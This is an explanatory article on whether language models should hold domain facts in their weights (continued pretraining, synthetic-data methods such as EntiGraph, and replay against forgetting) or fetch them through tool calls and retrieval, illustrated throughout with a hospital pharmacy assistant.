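# Trained-in knowledge or tools: how language models should get their facts, and when they should look them up

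## Knowledge in the weights and knowledge from tools

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text. It can answer a factual question from its parameters (or "weights"), the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or it can first get text from a search engine, a database or another program and answer with the help of that text. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its parameters without an outside source. A closed-book test measures only that recall, while an open-book test gives the model access to outside text.

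Anyone who builds a product on a language model has to decide whether its facts should come from the model's weights or from tools. Suppose a pharmacist asks a hospital pharmacy's assistant how warfarin works, whether it interacts with goji berries, and which injectable drugs are on this month's shortage list. Warfarin is an old and widely used blood thinner, and its mechanism is in pharmacology textbooks and will be the same next year. The goji berry interaction appears in only a handful of case reports, and the shortage list changes.

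### How training stores facts

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it works through a huge body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how models can go on learning, write the quantity that training reduces as

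$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in the formula mentions facts. But the sentence "warfarin blocks the recycling of vitamin" continues with "K", and a model that has stored the association incurs a smaller loss there than one that guesses among the vitamins. A question is then one more text to continue: *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) expresses factual question answering simply as $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$.

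*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines how models store facts during training. The researchers trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. No attribute could be inferred from another, so a model could predict them only by recall, and it was tested on wordings it had not seen for that person. Learning went through three phases. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Progress then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, the models learned each person's attributes.

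During the stall, the network's attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, were forming the circuit that recall depends on. When the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model already past the stall, the stall disappeared. The facts seem to be stored mainly in the feed-forward layers, which act roughly like a lookup table that takes in a representation of the name and returns the attributes. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises the wider literature in the same terms. The main experiments used models of only 44 million parameters, though earlier work found that small models trained on such biographies store facts much as large ones do.

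A model needs to see a fact in hundreds to thousands of varied forms to store it in its weights, according to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024). Descriptions of how warfarin works easily reach that number in training data, but descriptions of its interaction with goji may not.

The knowledge in the weights is also fixed when training ends, because the developer freezes the parameters and nothing a user types afterwards changes them. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives 30 April 2026 for that model. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, has a cutoff in June. A model's knowledge can become less reliable months before its training data ends. Anthropic trained its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025, according to the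 company's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, but its *Claude Fable 5.1* overview, which compares several models, dates Haiku's reliable knowledge only to February of that year. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so the training data contains fewer accounts of events from just before the cutoff.

### Training a finished model further

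Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on new text, here a domain corpus, using the same next-token objective. For the pharmacy, that corpus might include drug monographs, treatment guidelines and journal articles. The corpora are usually large. Yang and colleagues list earlier projects in medicine, law, mathematics and code, and the smallest of them used about 15 billion tokens.

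Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs looks almost identical on paper. Chen and colleagues give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

where $x_i$ is an instruction or question, $y_i$ the desired response, $N$ the number of pairs and $\theta$ the parameters. Training now scores only the response, and the dataset is typically far smaller. Its main effect seems to be on access. In the theoretical account of *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), next-token pretraining acquires the facts and fine-tuning connects the question-answer format to what is already there. A thousand worked questions about warfarin would, on this view, make the assistant better at answering in the form a pharmacist wants, and do much less to teach it pharmacology it had never met.

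Either kind of training can make a model lose old facts as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues continued training their models on biographies of new people. They call this fine-tuning, but since the text had the same form as before, it is closer to continued pretraining on a small corpus. Within the first few hundred steps, recall of the original people collapsed, while the models learned almost nothing about the new ones. The models did learn the new facts with longer training, and mixing old biographies into the new data restored some of the lost recall.

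### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes. Outside software runs the request, and the result is added to the model's context. The context is the text the model is given when it generates the next token: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything else the application has put there. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes five steps, which would apply to the shortage question as follows.

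1. The application sends the model the pharmacist's question together with a description of each available tool. A description has a name (say, `shortage_lookup`), a sentence or two on what the tool does and when to use it, and a specification of the arguments it accepts. These descriptions take up room in the context, and OpenAI bills them as input.
2. The model generates tokens as usual, but in place of an answer it writes a request: the name `shortage_lookup` with the arguments `month: 2026-12` and `form: injectable`.
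3. The application runs the query against the shortage database. The model executes nothing and never sees the code behind the tool.
4. The application sends the model the earlier material again, now with the request and the database's reply attached.
5. The model continues from this longer context. It writes the answer, or it asks for another call.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) expresses this formally. Given a question $q$ and a set of tool descriptions $\mathcal{T}$, the model $M$ samples a text $s \sim P_M(s \mid q, \mathcal{T})$. If $s$ contains a call $c$, the system runs it and obtains a result $r$, and the model then samples $s' \sim P_M(s' \mid q, \mathcal{T}, c, r)$. The tool call adds $c$ and $r$ to what the model conditions on but leaves $P_M$ unchanged, whereas continued pretraining changes $P_M$ itself.

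So knowledge from a tool lasts only as long as the context that holds it. Willison (2026) reproduced a passage of Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that describes how Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. The passage adds that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice", so Claude would not know of them in a conversation without it. The notice doesn't involve a tool call, but a search result in the context works the same way.

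### One search or many

The simplest way to give a model outside text is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document store and places them in the context before the model answers. The model has no say in the retrieval. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a basic version in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. For every test question, the system takes the five best-matching passages from a fixed index and puts them before the question. The model has to work with those five passages even if they are irrelevant.

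A tool-augmented agent chooses which tools to call and what inputs to give them, over one or more steps. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a search loop in which the model searches, reads the results, and decides whether to search again, until it has what it needs or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Unlike one-shot RAG, an agent that finds nothing under "goji" can try again with the plant's Latin name.

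In 2020, REALM trained a retriever and a language model together, and the paper that introduced RAG gave a text generator passages retrieved from Wikipedia. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT used a version of GPT-3 to search and read the web through a text-based browser. In 2023, Toolformer, from Meta, showed that a model could learn where to insert calls to a search engine, a calculator and other tools from examples it had largely generated itself.

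### False answers and outdated answers

A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. An answer is stale, rather than hallucinated, if it was once true but no longer is. Suppose the training data included a shortage list from the spring with a certain antibiotic on it, and supply has since recovered. An assistant that still reports the shortage is giving a stale answer, because the model correctly learned a fact that later changed. If it reports a shortage of a drug that was never scarce, it is hallucinating.

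The pharmacist cannot tell a stale answer from a hallucinated one by reading it, since both are written in the same fluent prose. The two errors need different fixes, though. A newer source corrects a stale answer, but it doesn't help when the model has invented a drug interaction that no source ever contained. Both errors can occur whether the model relies on its weights or on tools. A database last updated in October will give stale answers in December, and a model can misreport an accurate search result. A model that guesses about an event after its cutoff is also hallucinating, even though the cutoff is why it had to guess.

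### Which route looks natural, and who chooses

A model can fail to recall a fact it saw in training, so a lookup may help even with a general-knowledge question such as how warfarin works. Anthropic's guidance counts general-knowledge questions among those that need no tool, and every tool call adds at least one round trip. But when Singh and colleagues let models search the text they had been pretrained on, the models gained 72–92% as much as they did from searching text they had never seen. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the figure may not carry over to the models a hospital would use.

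The goji question seems to call for a lookup, but a search on a rare pairing may return passages about some other herb, or nothing, and an empty result does not show that the combination is safe. A developer could instead rewrite the few case reports in many forms and train the model on those. The shortage list seems to require a tool, but the model may not call it, because it has older lists in its parameters and can write a plausible answer from them.

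That last problem is in the model, and no choice of database will fix it. Before any question arrives, the developer decides where knowledge should be stored by choosing whether to continue pretraining, which tools to connect and how to describe them. The product can limit these choices. OpenAI lists function calling as supported on GPT-6 Astra and fine-tuning as not supported, so a hospital that wants its knowledge in the weights must start from another model. For each question, the model then chooses from what the developer has provided. By default, OpenAI lets the model make no tool calls, one or several, but a developer can require a call or forbid them all. Anthropic warns developers upgrading to Claude Fable 5.1 that a request that forces a tool call returns an error, which leaves more of the decision to the model.

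Judging the model's choice takes two separate measures. There is true need when the model cannot answer the question adequately without help. Tool utility is the change in answer quality that a call produces on that question:

$$U(q) = \text{quality with the call} - \text{quality without it}$$

The utility of a tool call can be negative, as when a misleading passage leads the model to abandon a fact it had recalled correctly. A call may also be useless even when the model needs help. For example, if the hospital's interaction database covers only prescription drugs, it won't help the assistant with a question about goji berries. Tool overuse is calling a tool that was not needed, and underuse is failing to call one that would have helped. Developers often train models to decide when to call tools through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score. An outcome-only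 reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it does not penalize needless calls that do no harm.

There are three positions on where a language model should get its facts. The first is to store them in the weights. Yang and colleagues expand a small collection of documents into a large and varied corpus and train a model on it, so that the model can answer without the originals. The second is to fetch facts with tools. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise, while tool use has no such limit. The third is to decide for each question, answering from the weights when they suffice and calling a tool when they do not. This works only as well as the model can tell the two cases apart.

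## The case for training domain knowledge into the model

Suppose the pharmacist asks when a patient on warfarin should have the next blood test and doesn't mention goji berries, but the attached history lists a daily glass of goji juice. A RAG system will probably fetch passages about blood tests. An agent could look up the interaction, but only if it already suspected one, so a better search engine would not help. A model that has learned the case reports can bring up the juice unasked.

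Trained-in knowledge has other advantages. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* that a RAG system has to store an index, query it for every question and process a longer context. They also expect a model to relate facts more freely when all of them are in its parameters, especially on indirect questions, where a simple search finds little. A retrieval system can combine only the passages it has fetched and can fit in its context. A small model that has learned the material also keeps working when the hospital's network is down, although a document store on the same machine would too.

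All of this assumes that training leaves the facts in a form the model can use, but the simplest kind of training does not do this when the corpus is small.

### Why the documents alone are not enough

The obvious procedure is continued pretraining on the hospital's own documents. Yang and colleagues tested this approach on 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY. Each text has 10 to 20 four-choice questions, and the researchers added the title and author to each question so that it made sense without the text. Before any further training, Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, answered 39.49% of the questions correctly closed-book. It did worse after continued pretraining on these texts, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes and the share of general text in the mix.

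They suggest two reasons. Heavy training on a narrow body of text may damage the model's general command of English. The articles also state each fact in too few ways, which exposes the model to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A". Next-token training on "goji berries grow on *Lycium barbarum*" trains a model to produce the Latin name from the common one, but not the reverse. A question that starts from the Latin name may get no useful answer.

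Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* that a model can memorize text almost perfectly and still fail to answer most questions about it. They trained Llama-2 7B on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until its perplexity on them fell to 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so a value of 1 means that the model predicts every token with near certainty. The trained model correctly answered only 27.6% of questions about the articles, up from 9.5% before training. The original model answered 72.2% correctly when it had the right article in its context.

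One of their examples, the article on *Oppenheimer*, suggests why. It states that "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without naming the film in that sentence. A model can learn to predict those words in that article without linking Lame to the film, but it needs that link to answer a question about who edited *Oppenheimer*.

### EntiGraph, step by step

Yang and colleagues call their remedy synthetic continued pretraining because a language model writes the larger corpus. In their method, EntiGraph, the model starts from the things a document mentions and writes about the connections between them.

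1. **Extract the entities.** A generator model (GPT-4 Turbo in the main experiment) reads one document and lists the important people, places, concepts and other named things in it. From a goji case report it might list warfarin, goji juice, the patient's bleeding and the clotting test that revealed the problem.
2. **Write about their relations.** The generator receives the document again, this time with two or three of the entities, and writes an analysis of how they interact in that document. The procedure repeats this for other pairs and triples.
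3. **Train on the result.** The target model continues pretraining on the generated texts. In the experiment, Llama 3 8B went through them twice, mixed with text from RedPajama, a public general-purpose dataset, to limit forgetting.

The second step supplies the variety. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and each is a different starting point for restating the same facts. EntiGraph turned 1.3 million source tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many.

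Training on synthetic text generated from the articles raised Llama 3 8B's closed-book accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%. GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 51.30% without this training. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling of the corpus raised it by about the same amount. Adding more plain paraphrases of the articles helped much less, and the researchers stopped generating them at 38 million tokens.

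Llama 3 8B without the extra training scored 60.35% when it could retrieve passages from the articles, a gain of 20.86 points. Training alone gained 16.73 points, 80% as much. The right article was among the top eight passages for 99.63% of the questions, so the small model's ability to use the passages, not retrieval, limited the RAG score. GPT-4 scored 86.09% with the relevant article in its context. The 80% figure therefore describes a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might gain more from the same passages.

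When Yang and colleagues also gave the trained model the retrieval system, it scored 62.60%. Both models nearly always received the right article, so the extra 2.25 points must come from how the trained model used the passages. The gain is modest, but a developer who has already built a search system may still have a reason to train the model.

The experiment closest to the goji case consists of a handful of examples. After further training to follow instructions, the model answered a question about how American dentistry had changed by drawing on one of the articles, though the question named neither the article nor its author. It also compared one writer's piece on dentistry with his piece on the film *Fight Club*, even though no synthetic text had discussed two articles together. Both answers fit the claim that a model can use trained-in knowledge without being pointed to it and combine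 it freely. However, the researchers chose the examples and did not measure how often this happens. They also did not let the model write its own searches, so the idea that knowledge helps a model decide what to look up is plausible but untested.

### Why rewriting can teach more than the original

It is odd that this works, since EntiGraph is meant to add no facts to the documents. Yang and colleagues explain it with a small mathematical model. There are $V$ entities, and the source states a relation from any one entity to any other with probability $p = \lambda / V$, so each entity has about $\lambda$ stated relations. In this setup, a language model trained on the source memorises only those relations.

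Each EntiGraph step picks two entities $x$ and $y$ at random and looks for a chain of stated relations that leads from $x$ to $y$. If there is one, the step writes out a direct relation from $x$ to every entity along the chain, and the model memorises those too. In a large collection of entities, the share of all pairs that the model knows then climbs towards

$$p + (1-\rho)^2, \qquad \text{where } \rho = e^{\lambda(\rho - 1)}$$

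and $\rho$ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. It is the probability that a chain starting from a random entity soon dies out. With 1,000 entities and $\lambda = 2$, the source states only 0.2% of the possible relations, but about 64% are within reach of someone who follows the chains.

One document might state that goji juice raised a patient's clotting time, and another that a long clotting time calls for a lower dose of warfarin. A model trained only on these two statements has no practice connecting the juice to the dose. Training it on a text that explains the connection provides that practice.

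The formula also explains why progress slows. Early steps mostly yield new relations, but later steps increasingly repeat what the model has already learned. A curve of this shape closely fitted the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens. The curve levels off at what a reader could deduce from the source, so rewriting can't teach the model how much juice the patient drank if no case report records it.

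### Does the student just copy a stronger teacher?

GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the synthetic corpus, had far more knowledge than Llama 3 8B, the model trained on it, so Llama may have learned from GPT-4's general knowledge and reasoning instead of from the articles. Yang (2026) tested this in a doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, by generating the corpus with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the trained model. Accuracy was lower throughout than with GPT-4 Turbo's corpus, but it rose at the same rate with more tokens and showed no sign of levelling off at 334 million. By then the trained model scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo did closed-book. The stronger generator evidently helps, but most of the effect does not depend on it.

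A generator can also invent things. The researchers sampled 150 sentences from the EntiGraph corpus and judged just over half to be subjective, as expected for commentary on fiction and journalism. The source supported 94.4% of the others, leaving about four unsupported sentences, and continued pretraining would train the model on those too. This hardly matters for essays about short stories, but a hospital would want to check the synthetic text before training on it.

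Yang also reports a run on transcripts of 15 technical lectures from the online course provider Coursera, which total only 124,000 tokens. Accuracy on the exam questions rose from 48.26% to 53.87%. The improvement is smaller than on QuALITY, but the material was harder and the synthetic corpus had only 32 million tokens.

### Later methods and larger corpora

Active Reading, which Lin and colleagues developed at Meta, lets the model choose its own study exercises. For each document, the model first proposes exercises, such as putting events on a timeline, drawing analogies or quizzing itself. It then carries out each one separately, and the results become training text.

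The researchers tested this on SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 obscure factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B initially scored 7.42%. Repeated training on the relevant Wikipedia pages raised its score to 15.92%, training on paraphrases to 25.74%, and training on synthetic question-answer pairs to 47.87%. Active Reading raised it to 66.25%, slightly above the 65.85% that the original model scored when given the right page. All the synthetic methods had a budget of about 4 billion words.

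The question-answer pairs did worse even though they covered slightly more of the facts in the test. Lin and colleagues think variety made the difference, because the texts from Active Reading repeated one another's wording least. They also found that the 8B model learned a little less from text written by a stronger 70B model than from its own.

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got similar results with a much simpler method. It repeatedly runs seven fixed prompts that ask a generator to explain a text's key concepts, draw a mind map, work out implications, write a case study and so on. On QuALITY, with 455 million tokens for each method, SPA scored 57.03%, against 56.22% for EntiGraph and 51.75% for Active Reading. SPA used an open generator that cost about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

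They also tested SEAL, an earlier system that uses reinforcement learning to train the generator, rewarding it when the student answers well. SEAL was ahead while the synthetic corpus was small, but with 120 million tokens made from 200 Wikipedia passages, SEAL scored 74.23% and SPA 91.27%. SEAL's generator had settled into a few repetitive patterns, so additional text from it taught the student little.

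The following results show how close training came to handing the untrained model the text.

| Test | Model and method | Closed-book, before | Closed-book, after | Untrained model with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3 8B, EntiGraph (Yang and colleagues) | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| SimpleWikiQA | Llama 3.1 8B, Active Reading (Lin and colleagues) | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B, Active Reading (Lin and colleagues) | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
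| SQuAD, 200 passages | Qwen2.5-7B, SPA (Tang and colleagues) | 31.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

For QuALITY a search system supplied the text, while in the other tests the researchers handed the model the right document.

Training nearly or fully caught up on short factual questions about a small set of passages. It fell well short on FinanceBench, which asks about the financial filings of public companies and is the closest of these tests to a professional domain. Active Reading still more than quadrupled the starting score there, while repeating the raw filings reached only 10.49%. Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to questions that need further reasoning. But the gap was just as wide on questions that only asked for information from a filing, where the trained model scored 66.18% and the untrained model, given the filing, scored 84.71%. Recalling exact details from long financial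 documents seems to be part of the problem.

Tang and colleagues found stronger evidence that trained-in facts combine well. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on MultiHop-RAG, whose questions each draw on several news articles. Training raised the model's score from 60.91% to 86.64% without access to the articles during the test. The high starting score means that many answers were guessable or already familiar, but training still added about 26 points.

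In most of these experiments, the model also studies little besides the documents that contain the answers. When Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles, up to 16 times as many, recall of the original facts dropped substantially, even though the larger set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. They later trained a model on synthetic text about all 6 million articles, making four passes over a trillion generated tokens mixed equally with ordinary pretraining data. It correctly answered 23.5% of SimpleQA, the benchmark from which SimpleWikiQA comes, compared with 7.3% for the Llama model it started from. A Llama model about 50 times larger, with 405 billion parameters, scored 17.1%. The method therefore works on a very large corpus, but recall is far lower than the small-corpus results suggest, which raises the separate question of how much a model of a given size can hold.

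### Questions before documents

A developer can also get more from the same documents by changing the order of training. The usual order is continued pretraining on documents, then fine-tuning on questions and answers. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning after the film articles added little, raising Llama-2 7B's score from 27.6% to 30.3%, even though this order looks sensible if fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to retrieve what it already stores.

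They then reversed the order, in a method called pre-instruction-tuning. The model first trains on 1,720 film articles together with practice questions and answers about them. It then trains on the 256 new articles it will be tested on, but never on the test questions. Accuracy rose to 45.4%, and to 48.1% when the model started with the practice questions alone before adding the film articles. For the 70-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 46.4% with the usual method to 62.7%.

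The researchers suggest that a model learns from questions which details people ask for and how they refer to them. A model that has learned who edited *Oppenheimer* from a question may then process the editing credit for *Barbie* differently. The cleanest comparison used identical practice data and changed only its order. The model scored 38.2% on the new films when it saw each practice question three times before the matching article, against 27.2% when the articles came before the questions. The gap was smaller, 45.9% against 43.2%, when the model cycled through all the practice material three times. In that setup, whichever came first, the model had seen every question before it reread the matching article in the second cycle.

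The practice material need not come from the same field. With practice articles on other subjects, the 7B model answered 36.9% of the film questions correctly, compared with 23.6% for the usual recipe in the same setting. A hospital could therefore use public drug information as practice material before training its model on internal guidelines. Even so, the 7B model's best closed-book score was 24 points lower than its score with the article provided.

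### Mixing domain text in from the start

If it helps to prepare a model before training it on specialised documents, it may also help to include those documents earlier in training. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* at DatologyAI, a company that works on training data. They pretrained models of 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Some models were trained only on general web text. For others, up to 5% of the tokens came from a specialised corpus of about 300 million tokens, repeated many times. The researchers then continued pretraining all the models on the specialised corpus alone, a step they call finetuning.

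When the experiment was repeated in three other domains, early mixing lowered the final loss on unseen domain text by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 2.0% for music in symbolic notation. These reductions are small, but loss falls slowly at this stage, and models without early mixing needed up to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. For proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. In chemistry, which general web text covers better, early mixing closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes.

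The benefit seems to come from less overfitting, in which a model learns the exact wording of its training text at the expense of anything that carries over to new text. At a 5% share, the model read the music corpus 33 times during pretraining. It still overfitted less in the final stage than a model that was seeing the corpus for the first time, apparently because the general text around the music had kept the model from memorising it. Baek and colleagues describe the loss on unseen domain text during pretraining as

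$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(T,\delta) = \underbrace{A\,T^{\,b(\delta)} + C(\delta)}_{\text{loss on the training text}} + \underbrace{G(\delta)\,T^{\,g(\delta)}}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

where $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $\delta$ the share that comes from the domain. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first part shrinks as training goes on. In the range where overfitting sets in, $g$ is positive and the second part grows. The best share therefore depends on the length of the run. From runs with shares of up to 5%, the formula correctly predicted that a 10% share would start to do harm after about 70 billion tokens.

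Early mixing is harder for a hospital because its corpus is small. With 30 million tokens of music, adding the corpus near the end of pretraining worked better than adding it early, and with 3 million the model overfitted even when the corpus was added late. Yang and colleagues' entire source corpus was smaller than that. A hospital would first have to expand its documents with a method like EntiGraph, which Baek and colleagues consider compatible with early mixing. It would also need control over pretraining, which a customer who starts from a finished model does not have. The effect on recall of individual facts is less certain, because the experiments measured loss and skills such as solving mathematics problems, where early mixing raised scores by up to 6 points.

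### Forgetting, and how far replay prevents it

The usual objection to any further training is catastrophic forgetting. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model on questions and then on the articles that answered them, its accuracy on those questions fell from almost perfect to about 30%.

The usual defence is replay, which means mixing some general pretraining text into the new training data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) expresses the idea as drawing each example from the pretraining data with probability $p$ and from the new data otherwise. On average, training then minimises

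$$(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$$

so a change to the weights that helps with the new documents but harms general ability now carries a cost. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that replaying 5–15% of earlier data consistently preserves general abilities, although the best share varies with the model and the task. The developer does not need the original pretraining data. Yang and colleagues used RedPajama as a stand-in for whatever Meta had trained Llama on.

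Replay can help a model learn new facts as well as keep old ones. In Lin and colleagues' larger runs, the model always trained on the SimpleWikiQA articles for 5,000 steps, while the researchers added more and more text from the rest of Wikipedia and from general pretraining data. Performance on both the new facts and older general-knowledge questions fell at first, then recovered once there was enough general text, even though the target articles had shrunk to 2.5% of the training data. The weaker models could still answer questions, but when the researchers asked one of them who won a certain award in 2010, it named someone who had won it in another year. The researchers do not know why general text helps a model keep such facts apart.

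Replay has limits, though. Baek and colleagues added 10% and 20% of general text to the final stage of training for models with no earlier training on the domain. This slowed overfitting, but the models still did worse on the domain than models that had trained on it early and had no replay. Early mixing also preserved more general ability, because those models needed to change less in the final stage. *Mix Early, Forget Less* reports the same pattern in several settings. Models balanced learning and retention better in later training when relevant data had made up a few percent of pretraining.

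The tests behind these conclusions measure averages, such as loss on general text or accuracy on a broad set of questions. A model can keep the same average while forgetting particular facts. For the pharmacy, the hospital would need to test the model on the drug knowledge it had before the added training, because the model could forget one important interaction and still score well on a general benchmark.

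### A domain model that gained almost nothing

In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) tried to turn Llama 3.2 3B into a statistics specialist. They continued its pretraining on passages from academic papers and definitions of statistical terms, then tested it on 287 multiple-choice questions from practice papers for AP Statistics, an American secondary-school exam. It scored 26.13% both before and after the training. Its score on school mathematics problems fell slightly, from 29.87% to 29.49%. Fine-tuning on statistical questions and answers then raised the mathematics score by about 4 points but did not change the exam score. The version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions scored 37.63% on the exam without any statistics training.

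Zeng and Huang conclude that exposure to domain text does little for a model that cannot yet follow instructions. That fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that a model learns more from documents once it has learned to answer questions. Zeng and Huang's corpus also consisted of existing text that no one had rewritten to relate its concepts to one another, a weakness that EntiGraph addresses.

The statistics model may also have learned something that this exam could not detect. Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 20%. The model's score stayed the same to two decimal places through two stages of training, which suggests that its answers barely depended on the questions. The researchers asked it to reply with a single letter and gave it no examples, whereas Yang and colleagues, who also tested a model without instruction training, showed theirs five worked examples before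 each question. For their final model, Zeng and Huang dropped continued pretraining and fine-tuned the instruction-trained version directly.

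## The case for keeping knowledge outside the model

The pharmacy's shortage database holds this month's list exactly. A pharmacist who finds a mistake can correct one row, and the next lookup returns the correction. To put the same list into a model's weights, a developer would have to restate every entry in many forms, train on the result, check what the model had forgotten, and repeat the process for next month's list. The result may still fall short of retrieval, as it did with EntiGraph.

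On this view, weights have limited room for facts, and storing facts there takes a lot of training. Developers should use the weights for abilities that a database lacks, such as understanding a question, working out what to look up, and reasoning about the results. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect that models could be much smaller and train much faster if they did not have to store facts. A developer can also inspect, correct or delete an entry in an outside store, whereas changing one fact in the weights usually takes further training and can damage other abilities.

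### How many facts fit in the weights

Houliston and colleagues treat a fact as a triple of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (amoxicillin, supply, scarce). A dataset gives one value for every pair of name and attribute, and the model must return that value when given the pair. They then work out how many parameters a model needs to store any dataset of a given size.

Suppose a model must store which of 10 drugs are scarce. Each drug is either scarce or not, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists. A model with fixed weights gives fixed answers, so it can match only one of them. Storing whichever list turns out to be true therefore requires at least 1,024 possible settings of the weights, which takes 10 bits, one for each drug. A better training method cannot lower this minimum, because with fewer settings some lists would have no model that matches them.

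The general case works the same way. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ settings. If there are $|\mathcal{N}|$ names, and attribute $a$ can take $|V_a|$ values, the number of possible datasets is the product of all the $|V_a|$, raised to the power $|\mathcal{N}|$. There must be at least as many settings as datasets, and taking logarithms gives

$$P \;\ge\; \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b}\sum_{a}\log_2 |V_a|$$

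Doubling the number of names doubles the minimum number of parameters. Attributes with many possible values also require more parameters. In the researchers' test data, a birth date with 16,800 possibilities takes 14 bits to store, while a birthplace with seven takes less than 3.

Real models store far less than this bound allows. Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number, but Houliston and colleagues cite an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that a model holds about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the same figure as the ceiling for a model at full precision. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 16 billion bits, or 320 million facts if we assume each fact takes 50 bits. Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), arrived at a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would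 raise the total to 576 million facts.

Feldman and colleagues extracted about 240 million entries when they turned Wikipedia into a store of facts, and 2.2 billion when they added a large collection of educational web pages. At 50 bits per entry, the larger store would fill 55 billion parameters. The facts would actually need fewer, since web pages repeat one another and many entries must record the same fact. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model cannot hold everything that people might ask about.

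Even 100,000 facts from a hospital's internal documents would take up only about 0.03% of the 16-billion-bit capacity. For a small domain corpus, capacity is therefore a weak argument against putting the facts in the model, and the training needed to add them is a stronger one.

The weights also already hold information when that training starts, and facts share them with skills. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models stored fewer facts when they had to learn an abstract task at the same time, such as judging whether a product review was positive. Facts also competed for space with other facts that could be inferred from them. This is a drawback for EntiGraph, which works by writing out such inferences. A model that looks up two facts can infer a third from them without having to store it.

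Overfilling a model may also make it lose facts that would otherwise have fit. The method in *In-Cell Learning* lets weights move only within limits so narrow that the model's published file stays the same. When the method had to fit 100,000 invented facts into a 1.7-billion-parameter model, nearly every adjustable value ended up at its limit and recall fell to 3.6%, which is worse than guessing. This is an extreme case, since ordinary training has far more room, but it suggests that an overloaded model can lose nearly everything.

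### Why a lookup has no such limit

Houliston and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can answer questions about any number of names without growing if it can query a database. Their construction needs at most eight layers. For the question "Is amoxicillin in short supply?", it would work as follows.

1. It recognises the fixed wording around the name, which identifies the attribute as supply.
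2. It writes the part of the query that asks for that attribute.
3. It copies the name, "amoxicillin", from the question into the query.
4. When the database replies, it copies the value into the answer.

None of these steps depends on which drug the question is about. Copying works just as well for a drug that comes on the market next year, so the model needs no extra parameters when the database gains a million rows. It needs more when the database gains new attributes, because it has to recognise the wording for each. In the proof, the number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes.

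A single model with a tool also works with every database that has the same attributes, so the hospital can replace November's list with December's without changing the model. By the counting argument, a model without a tool needs different weights for each list.

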